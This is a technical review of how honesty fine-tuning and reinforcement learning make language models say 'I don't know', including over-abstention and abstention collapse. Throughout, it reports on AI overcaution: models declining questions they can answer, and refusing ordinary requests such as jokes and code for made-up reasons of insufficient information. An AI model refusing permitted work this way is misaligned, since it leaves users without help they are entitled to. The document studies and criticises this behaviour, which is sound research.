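Supervised honesty fine-tuning has no explicit error penalty, but its labels imply one. The calculations here and in the next subsection are illustrations based on simple assumptions, not experimental findings.

Cheng and colleagues count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the question is labeled known with probability p¹⁰. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time is therefore labeled known only 35% of the time, and at 95% accuracy the figure is 60%. At 90% accuracy, the training target is more likely to be "I don't know" than the right answer.

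Now suppose the model learns these label frequencies exactly, and then either answers or abstains, whichever is more likely. It answers only if p¹⁰ is above one half, which requires p to be above 0.93. Under Chow's rule, that threshold corresponds to an error penalty of about 14. Other labeling rules imply very different penalties:

| A question counts as known if | Chance of being right at which the label is a coin flip | Equivalent error penalty |
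|---|---|---|
| All 10 samples are right | 93% | 14 |
| At least 8 of 10 are right | 74% | 2.9 |
| A single sample is right | 50% | 1 |
| At least 1 of 10 is right | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| At least 1 of 256 is right | 0.27% | 0.003 |

The first rule suits a setting where one error outweighs a dozen right answers, while the last barely penalizes errors. Researchers have used both to teach models to say "I don't know", so two models trained this way may abstain at very different levels of confidence.

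Grading mistakes make a strict rule even stricter. If the grading program marked 3% of right answers wrong at random, a question that the model always gets right would pass all ten checks only 74% of the time.

### How the mix of training examples moves the threshold

The proportion of "I don't know" examples in training can shift the threshold again. Suppose 40% of the questions a model will face are unknown to it, but 80% of its training examples say "I don't know". The odds that a question is unknown are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in ordinary use and 0.8/0.2, or 4, in training, which is six times as high. If the developer changed only the proportion of each kind of question, then by Bayes' rule the odds for each individual question are also six times as high in training.

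If a question has a 30% chance of being unknown, judging by everything the model can detect about it, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by six gives 2.57, a probability of 72%. A model that has learned the training proportions will treat the question as probably unknown, so its most likely output is a refusal. The same happens to every question whose real chance of being unknown is between 14% and 50%.

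The two effects can also combine. Under the all-ten rule, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of the label "unknown". If the mix then raises the odds of that label sixfold, the chance becomes 80%. The model would answer only questions that it gets right more than about 98.5% of the time, which matches an error penalty of roughly 64. A strict label rule and a lopsided dataset would produce this penalty without anyone choosing it.

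In real training, a model has only imperfect signals of what it knows. If it had none, the training mix alone would determine its behavior, so it would decline every question after training on the 80% set and answer every question after training on a 40% set. The refusal is also usually one fixed sentence, while right answers vary in wording, so the refusal can be the single most likely output even when its probability is below one half.

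Cheng and colleagues found that a model declines more often when more of its training questions are labelled "I don't know". In the simple calculation, giving each known example six times the weight of an unknown one would cancel the effect of the mix, but it would not loosen the label rule.

### A quiz, a search assistant and a clinic

A quiz contestant should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers. Someone using a search assistant can often check an answer, but a wrong one wastes time, so a penalty of 1 might be reasonable. A clinic that asks about a drug dose might set the penalty at 9 or higher.

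A compromise threshold does badly in all three settings. If the model with five groups of questions always uses a threshold of 0.75, it gives 360 right answers and 40 wrong ones. In the quiz it scores 360, when answering everything would have earned 600. In the search assistant it scores 320 out of a possible 400. In the clinic it scores 0, the same as a model that never answers, when a threshold of 0.9 would have earned 100.

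The right penalty also depends on what happens after an abstention. If a pharmacist is in the next room, "I don't know" does the clinic very little harm. If nobody else is available, it may delay treatment, and a fairly reliable answer may be better than none.

Even a single clinic needs more than one threshold, because a mistake about its opening hours does less harm than a mistake about a dose. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the cost of rejection vary with the input, which gives each question its own threshold. These costs are hard to determine. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking.

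## Supervised fine-tuning experiments

Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that honesty fine-tuning can cause over-abstention, using small open models, mostly from Meta's first three Llama generations. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but later studies still build on the same training methods.

### The first recipes

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer. They used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The models were much more accurate on the questions they were sure about than ordinary fine-tuned models were on all questions. This comparison leaves out every question the models were unsure about, so it can't show how many correct answers they marked as unsure, and a model that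 was sure of only ten easy questions could score 100%.

The other measure, average precision, ranks a model's answers by confidence and is high when correct answers come before wrong ones. On ParaRel questions from familiar subject areas, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was less than half a point for every model. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 17 points on familiar MMLU subjects, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost more than three points on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects. Average precision doesn't count lost answers either, because it covers every confidence cutoff instead of the one the model uses.

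Yang and colleagues, also in 2023, counted the answers a model lost after honesty fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, and the model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of them. Besides the Absolute and Multisample methods, they tried one called Confidence, which labels questions as Absolute does but starts each known answer with a statement of confidence in numbers or words, such as "I'm about 90% confident". The last column below shows results on clearly worded questions from Natural Questions, which they did not use in training.

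| Version | Right answers lost to abstention, TriviaQA | Prudence, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Right answers lost to abstention, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 33.8% | 64.7% | 5.0% |
| Absolute | 9.9% | 47.7% | 71.3% | 9.8% |
| Confidence, in numbers | 12.4% | 61.1% | 69.8% | 12.2% |
| Confidence, in words | 10.7% | 58.9% | 73.3% | 13.6% |
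| Multisample | 15.9% | 67.7% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

A prompt alone can cause over-abstention. When a prompt allowed the original model to say it couldn't answer, the model gave an eighth fewer right answers on TriviaQA. Absolute lost fewer right answers and prevented more errors.

Multisample had the best honesty score but lost the most right answers. Per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, it lost about 117 right answers, compared with 73 for Absolute, and prevented perhaps 50 more errors than Absolute did. Multisample is therefore the better choice only if an error does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good. On Natural Questions, it lost almost a quarter of the original model's right answers.

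Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Yang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions that the original model answered perfectly. They counted 94 of Multisample's replies to these questions as abstentions, but 962 of its replies contained the right answer. So at least 56 of the 94 must have included the right answer alongside a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with". Users would have seen those answers, though they might have trusted them less.

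### Strict labels and preference optimization

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues applied their much stricter all-ten rule to Llama-2-7b-chat, counting a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times in a row. By that rule, 45% of the 11,313 TriviaQA test questions were known. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered only 35% of the questions. It was right on 83% of those, but it declined 43% of the known questions.

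Zhu and colleagues cite this experiment as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 28.57%, but 45.05% is the share of test questions labelled "known". Cheng and colleagues' table gives no accuracy for the model before training. It was almost certainly higher than 45.05%, because a model also gets many questions right that it can't answer correctly ten times out of ten. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, the same model got 54.0% of TriviaQA right. Prompts and grading differ between the two studies, but the real loss was probably nearer 25 percentage points than 16. Zhu and colleagues' figures for Natural Questions, 24.65% and 15.93%, contain the same mistake.

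To reduce the excess caution, Cheng and colleagues tried preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies instead of single targets. They first fine-tuned the model on half of the data and sampled its replies to the other half. For a question the model could answer, they paired a correct reply as the better one with "I don't know" as the worse one. This marked the abstention as a mistake, which supervised fine-tuning never does. For a question it could not answer, "I don't know" was the better reply and a wrong answer was the worse one.

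They used the pairs in three ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. The other two methods first train a separate reward model to score replies. Best-of-ten sampling draws ten replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores for reinforcement learning. In this table, "handled properly" means that the model answered correctly or declined a question labeled "unknown".

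| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Declined "unknown" questions, TriviaQA | Handled properly, TriviaQA | Handled properly, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

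The paper's headline figure of 78.96% comes from best-of-ten sampling, which generates ten replies per question. DPO does nearly as well with one reply and recovers almost 11 percentage points of correct answers. It also makes the model answer more questions labeled "unknown", which are those it doesn't reliably know. Answers to these questions rise from 9% to 16% of the whole test set. On Natural Questions, where three-quarters of the labels are "unknown", answering more of them lowers the total score. Preference optimization thus lowered the model's threshold for answering, and how much this helped depended on how many hard questions the test contained.

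Preference training can also make a model decline more requests. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training, on 500 requests for a biography. The model declined 9 of them after supervised fine-tuning and 200 after DPO.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the label threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, retraining the model each time. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer right answers and more proper abstentions, and the share of questions it handled properly kept rising. They conclude that raising the threshold makes a model more truthful but less helpful. But the test labels change along with the threshold, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A model that declined every question would be scored as handling 55% of them properly at a threshold of 1.0, and a smaller share at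 a lower threshold.

The team also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels built from other models. With labels from Baichuan2-7B, it declined 81% of the questions that it could answer ten times out of ten, and with labels from Mistral 7B it declined 61%. The mismatch between the labels and the model's own knowledge may not be the only reason, because both sets also contained more "I don't know" targets. When trained on their own labels, Llama 2 7B knew but declined 19.2% of all test questions, and the 70B version 10.8%. That comparison is also uneven, because the larger model knows more and so had fewer "I don't know" examples in its training.

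For the 70B model, the team used the checkpoint from the end of training because the usual choice, the one with the lowest validation loss, tended to decline many questions it could answer.

### CRaFT and its two proposed causes

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT, a method of choosing training data, to counter two causes they propose for over-abstention: similar questions with opposite training targets, and labels that become outdated during training.

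The paper measured how often look-alike questions have opposite targets, which it calls static conflict. It compared the model's last-layer representation of each "I don't know" question with those of the known questions, looking for a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Plain correctness labels produced many such pairs, and selecting questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness produced fewer.

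They argue that a tiny change in a representation can make correctness jump, while certainty changes smoothly. But for multiple-choice questions, they define correctness as the probability of the right option, which also changes smoothly. A simpler explanation is that any cutoff puts some nearly identical questions on opposite sides, while choosing extreme cases on a second score leaves a gap between the two groups.

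To look for outdated labels (dynamic conflict), they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered reliably, which they call rehearsal training, and then retested it. On MMLU, 69% of the questions with a correctness score below 0.5 improved. They highlight this figure, but with the same amount of rehearsal on TriviaQA, only 12% improved.

Even the MMLU figure is weak evidence that the model had gained access to new answers. Only about 13% of the remaining questions improved, and any increase in the right option's probability counts as an improvement, even one from 10% to 11%. Rehearsal could have produced this pattern just by making the model less sure of its choices, which would raise the right option's probability wherever the model had favored a wrong one.

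CRaFT selects its training data as follows:

1. Score every question for correctness and certainty. For open questions, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are. For multiple-choice questions, both scores come from the probabilities of the options.
2. Run rehearsal training on a copy of the model and record how each correctness score changes.
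3. Put questions at or above the correctness cutoff in the known group. Put those below it in the unknown group only if their scores fell during rehearsal, and discard the rest.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
5. Keep the answers to the known questions, replace the others with "I don't know", and fine-tune the original model.

Taken literally, step 3 discards open questions that the model got wrong in all ten tries, because their scores are zero and can't fall. Those are the questions that most deserve an "I don't know". A figure caption in the paper describes a looser rule that drops only questions whose scores rise, which is probably closer to what the authors ran. A related weakness of step 4 is that it favors unknown questions on which the model wavers, so confident mistakes are the least likely to get an "I don't know"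 target.

### What happened to right and wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested CRaFT on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained on MMLU and tested on MMLU and ARC-c, then trained on TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and test | Original | Prompt only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain refusal tuning | CRaFT |
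|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 36.4 / 38.9 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2, ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 44.4 / 35.7 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 37.0 / 21.7 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 20.8 / 38.6 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
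| Llama 3, ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT has a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score than plain refusal tuning in all eight rows of results, which the paper presents as reducing over-refusal, but it gives fewer right answers in seven of them. On TriviaQA with Llama 3, CRaFT scores 21.5 and plain refusal tuning scores 18.8. CRaFT answers fewer questions correctly (43.5% versus 45.4%) and abstains more often than plain refusal tuning. It scores higher because its rate of wrong answers is 2.3 points lower and the score counts each wrong answer as heavily as two right ones. If each wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the original model would score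 33.6, ahead of CRaFT (32.6) and plain refusal tuning (32.2).

Refusal labels explain only part of the lost answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used no such labels, lowered Llama 3's right answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. Some of that drop may come from the test prompt, which told every version except the original to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. But only 6.9% of replies were neither right nor wrong, too few to account for a drop of 11.8 points. Wrong answers also rose, so the model had evidently become worse at producing facts.

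Yang and colleagues saw similar damage earlier. On the 1,000 questions that their original model answered perfectly, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 87.7%, while every version trained to abstain stayed above 95%. They suspect that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. "I don't know" targets avoid that harm, so subtracting the accuracy drop under ordinary fine-tuning from the drop under refusal tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal labels.

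The paper also tests CRaFT's two filters separately, and the results give mixed support for the proposed causes. Adding only the certainty filter to plain refusal tuning increased right answers in all four open-question tests but reduced them in all four multiple-choice tests. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, right answers rose by 3.9 points and wrong answers by 2.2, as the theory predicts. The filter based on rehearsal training, used alone, reduced right answers in all eight tests. If outdated labels were a major reason for lost answers, removing them should have restored some.

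One likely reason is that these filters change which questions have "I don't know" as the target answer, but not how many. Every refusal-trained model in the comparison saw four "I don't know" examples for each known question. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3's correctness was below 0.5 on about 48% of the TriviaQA training questions and about 37% of the MMLU ones. The fixed mix therefore raised the odds of an "I don't know" label roughly fourfold on TriviaQA and sevenfold on MMLU. By the simple calculation for unbalanced training data, that increase alone would make a model decline many questions it could answer.

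### Choosing examples by their effect on the weights

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, try to predict how each "I don't know" example will affect the model. They compute the example's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, training on one also helps the model learn the other. The measure of this is their dot product:

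influence of example x = g(x) · ḡ

where g(x) is the gradient of the example and ḡ is an average gradient over a group of examples.

In its first step, GRAIT computes ḡ, the average gradient over all unknown questions with "I don't know" as the target. It keeps the examples with the highest influence because they teach abstention most efficiently. In the second step, it computes the average gradient that known questions would produce if their target were also "I don't know", and subtracts this from ḡ. An example then gets a large training weight if it teaches the model to decline unknown questions without also teaching it to decline known ones.

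The second step, which targets over-abstention, has a small effect. Across the same two models and four tests, it raised the share of right answers by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The first step has a much larger effect, mainly because it reduces errors. With Llama 3 on TriviaQA, GRAIT gives 55.3% right and 18.3% wrong answers, compared with 57.8% and 27.7% for CRaFT. GRAIT gives fewer wrong answers than CRaFT in all eight model-test combinations and fewer right answers in seven, so most of its advantage again comes from avoiding errors.

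These CRaFT figures differ greatly from the earlier 43.5% and 10.9%. The first paper's TriviaQA experiments adjusted all of the model's weights, while the second's used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Plain refusal tuning changed just as much, from 45.4% right and 13.2% wrong to 56.6% and 28.3%. The choice of training technique thus affected lost answers far more than the choice of filter did, and it also affects the ranking. GRAIT's Truthful Helpfulness Score of 18.5 on this test is well above CRaFT's 2.0 with LoRA, but slightly below plain refusal tuning's 18.8 when all weights were adjusted. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, GRAIT has the highest score of them all, at 37.0.

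An experiment on the known examples casts doubt on the idea that look-alike questions cause over-abstention. With Llama 3 on MMLU, the authors kept the "I don't know" examples the same and chose the known ones in three ways:

| Known examples chosen | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% |
| At random | 61.4% | 20.5% |
| Those with the lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% |

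Known questions with low correctness are the most likely to resemble unknown questions, so the last row should have the most conflict, but it has the fewest abstentions. The paper suggests that similar questions with different targets make it harder for the model to learn to decline. When the two groups are far apart, a model may learn to answer only questions as easy as the known ones it saw in training. On this evidence, separating known and unknown questions more clearly in the training data can make over-abstention worse.

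The researchers expect over-abstention to shrink but never disappear. On MMLU, they found that the examples that most strongly teach a model to decline unknown questions are usually also the ones that most strongly teach it to decline known ones (correlation 0.886).

### Removing unfamiliar facts from ordinary training data

The methods described so far train on short questions with a single answer. Becker and colleagues instead start with ordinary instruction data, using 3,468 prompts and replies from the Open Assistant collection, including explanations, code and creative writing. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes facts from the replies if the model hasn't already learned them.

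GPT-5 mini first splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one. Qwen3-4B-Base, the Alibaba model to be trained, answers every question twice. A factual claim stays if at least two of its five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed this test, or replaces it with a refusal if it judges that too little remains. This process kept about 79% of the factual claims and turned 302 replies, just under 9%, into refusals.

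The team then asked for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other things, such as companies and places, and checked every claim in the answers. They compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary fine-tuning and with UNIT-cut, an earlier method that deletes claims the model assigns a low probability.

| Result | Ordinary fine-tuning | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 3 | 252 |
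| True claims in biographies | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims that were true | 36.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |
| Descriptions declined | 2 | 0 | 55 |
| True claims in descriptions | 8,059 | 8,111 | 6,157 |
| Share of claims that were true | 76.6% | 81.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite is the most reliable when it answers, but it halves the number of true claims in the biographies. UNIT-cut improves reliability about half as much on biographies and more than half as much on descriptions, but it loses almost no true claims and adds almost no refusals. UNIT-cut is clearly the better choice for a user who wants information and can tolerate some errors.

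Declining most of the biographies lost little accurate information. The ordinary fine-tuned model answered 248 of the 252 declined requests, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Only one answer, about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was at least 70% true. Over-abstention was more common among the descriptions. Of the 55 that Recall Rewrite declined, the ordinary model got eight mostly right, including one about the blood thinner Lovenox in which all 21 claims were true.

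Honesty fine-tuning lost more helpfulness on short questions. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that rest on false premises or invented concepts. The precision and recall they report imply that Recall Rewrite declined about 47% of the answerable questions in the part based on Natural Questions, compared with about 24% for ordinary fine-tuning. "Answerable" means only that an answer exists, so a 4-billion-parameter model would have got many of these wrong. The study doesn't show how many it would have got right.

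The most informative experiment varied the facts in the training data while keeping 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies. When the replies contained only factual claims that the model knew, it declined 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half of the claims were unknown to it and 4 when all of them were. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts therefore seems to cancel most of the refusals' effect, which fits GRAIT's result with clearly separated examples. The replies differed in length across the three versions, so the comparison isn't perfect.

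The number of refusals in the training data also matters. With the usual filter but only 100 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. A developer can thus adjust the model's caution by changing which facts or how many refusals the training data includes, but both require retraining.

Some over-abstention came from mistakes in building the data. In seven cases, GPT-5 mini replaced a reply with a refusal even though the filter had removed nothing. One of these replies answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the filter had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, and more than half of those replies contained code. A request for a program to generate a number sequence was given a refusal because of one disputed claim about how to number the terms.

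The filter also measured the model's knowledge inaccurately. One reply gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The questions used to test this claim asked for both the year and the city. The model gave 1596 in nine of its ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the filter removed the claim, although it kept a nearly identical one.

Training spread these mistakes to new kinds of request. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, the Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of 541 prompts. Most of the 30 asked for creative writing such as jokes, poems and riddles. The stated reason was insufficient information, although writing a joke requires very little. The training data included refusals to tell a joke and to draw a cat in text characters. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal whenever the filter has removed no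 claims, which would have caught seven of the 302.

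## Reinforcement learning experiments and abstention collapse

Reinforcement learning doesn't train on fixed targets, so it avoids the outdated "I don't know" labels of supervised fine-tuning. But it can cause abstention collapse, in which training pushes a model toward declining nearly every question, including ones it can answer.

### Grading replies against each other

Most of these studies use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, often eight, and the method compares each reply's reward with the rest:

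advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. The two-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward gives an abstention 0 instead of −1. Putting these rewards into the formula gives the following advantages for three example groups:

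| Group of eight replies | Abstention, two-valued | Wrong answer, two-valued | Abstention, three-valued | Wrong answer, three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 right, 3 abstentions, 4 wrong | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 2 abstentions, 1 wrong | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The two-valued reward scores an abstention the same as an error. It gives no signal on a question the model can't answer, and it discourages abstentions and errors equally on any other question. The three-valued reward always scores an abstention above an error, and it discourages abstention when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but the second row is an exception.

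They trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for models that can read retrieved documents, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. Each cell gives the average percentage of right answers, then of wrong answers.

| Model | Prompt only | R-Tuning | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
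| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Training with the three-valued reward removed most of the original models' errors and few of their right answers. The two-valued column is a better baseline for measuring the right answers lost to abstention, because it shows how the same models performed after the same amount of training. Against that baseline, models trained with the three-valued reward gave 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers and 29 to 58 points fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

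TruthRL also caused less abstention than R-Tuning on questions the model could answer. On grade-school math problems, which were not part of the training, the R-Tuning version of Llama declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL version declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions full credit on questions that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Adding this to the three-valued reward lowered the average score (right minus wrong) from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels marking these questions went out of date as the model learned.

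### Early collapse and three attempted repairs

*KARL* reports a much worse result with the same three-valued reward. As Llama 3.1 8B trained on Natural Questions without documents, its abstentions rose and its correct answers fell. With batches of 64, the model soon declined every question. It could not recover, because eight abstentions in a group all receive the same reward and so give the model nothing to learn from.

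They traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, as in the first row of the advantages table. These groups always push the model toward abstention. Early in training, they were also the most common of the groups that affect abstention, so the model learned to decline before it learned which questions it could answer.

Their fix scores an abstention −1, the same as an error, if any reply in the group is right, and 1 if none is. Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which does not encourage abstention when every attempt fails. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

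| Training, tested on Natural Questions | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL recovers many lost answers, but it also brings back errors. For Llama, right answers rise by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 5.2. For Qwen, right answers rise by 14.4 points and wrong answers by 19.1, which is worthwhile only if an error does less than three-quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore comes from a lower threshold for answering.

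The first stage seems to account for most of the recovery, since Llama got only 36.0% right when trained with the new reward alone from the start. This may be because abstention makes further abstention more rewarding. A simple calculation illustrates this, assuming eight replies per question and ignoring the division by the standard deviation. If the model always attempts an answer, one more attempt earns more than an abstention when its chance of being right is above about 20%. That threshold rises to 31% if the model attempts half the time and 63% if it attempts a tenth of the time, because fewer attempts make it less likely that the group contains a right answer.

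Too much of the accuracy-only reward caused the opposite failure. After a first stage that used only this reward, Llama never abstained. The second stage therefore had no abstentions to reward, and Llama ended with 44.5% wrong answers.

*TIAR*, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues, adds its correction of 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the success rate of the group's attempts. They first added this term to the reward, but that changed the group average and weakened the signal for rare right answers on hard questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

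The adjustment is unlikely to prevent the collapse seen in KARL. In a group with only errors and abstentions, p is zero, so the method adds 1 to an advantage that already favors abstention. It has no effect in a group with no attempts. The measured benefit is also small. After 20 training steps on 656 questions, TIAR beat TruthRL at abstaining on 17 of 31 test sets and was more accurate on 11 of 24, about what chance would produce. The test, AbstentionBench, is weighted toward defective questions, such as those with false premises, so it provides little evidence about answers lost through caution. Pan, Zhao and colleagues contrast their method with a semantic confidence reward by Hao An and Yang Xu, which groups sampled answers by meaning and compares each cluster's size with a hand-set threshold.

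*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed reward for abstaining can produce too much abstention or too little. Errors earned 0, right answers earned 1, and abstentions earned 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the run. An abstention reward of 0.5 on this scale is equivalent to TruthRL's 0, because GRPO's formula cancels any uniform shift or scaling of the rewards. During training on math problems, Llama 3.1 8B began declining every question when the abstention reward was 0.5 or 0.8. Its scores across five math tests imply that right answers fell from 19.1% to about 5.6% at 0.5. Qwen3 8B, which answered about 75% of the same test questions correctly, hardly learned to abstain at any setting.

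UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other and skips any group that lacks one or the other. That removes the groups that KARL blames for collapse. An abstention's advantage is then the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W/(A + W)] × (1 − A) − [R/(R + W)] × A

where R, W and A are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term encourages abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model is already abstaining a lot and could be right.

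On the math tests, the repaired Llama kept almost all of the original model's right answers (19.0% on average) while declining about 39% of the questions. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B's right answers fell from 56.6% to 48.0% and its wrong answers fell from 43.4% to 22.9%, which is a reasonable trade unless errors matter very little.

However, the formula pushes the model toward a mixture of answers and abstentions on every question, whereas under Chow's rule it would always answer some questions and always decline others. For a question that the model gets right in nine of ten attempts, γ reaches zero when the model abstains about 22% of the time. The figure is 44% for a question it gets right in five of ten attempts, and 72% for one in ten. The fix also doesn't reliably prevent heavy abstention. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with UCPO on Natural Questions, the two Qwen models answered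 only 15% and 17% of the test questions, compared with about 50% for each after TruthRL.

### Why the model gets stuck

Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that doesn't depend on GRPO. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Developers expect the penalty to pull the model back if training goes too far. Che and colleagues prove that this pull disappears just when it is needed to correct an abstaining model.

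Let P be the model's chance of attempting a question, and let v be the internal score that sets it, with P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If an attempt earns m on average and an abstention earns 0, the total push on v is

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The reward contributes m, and the pull back to the original model contributes the other term in the brackets. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half of the time, about 0.01 when it attempts one time in a hundred, and almost zero when it never attempts. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no reward signal and almost no pull back.

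The shared factor alone doesn't cause collapse. The proof needs three conditions:

1. Answering every question would lose points on average.
2. All questions share one internal signal with a limited range, so a change made for one question affects the others.
3. Abstaining is something the model does during training, rather than a decision made afterward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model faces 400 questions that it gets right 90% of the time and 600 that it gets right 20% of the time. Answering the first group gains an average of 0.6 points per question, or 240 in total, while answering the second loses 2.2 per question, or 1,320 in total. If the model could adjust its behavior on each question separately, it would learn to answer the first group and decline the second. But if a shared signal shifts its behavior on both groups together,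 the loss on the second outweighs the gain on the first, and the model begins to decline both.

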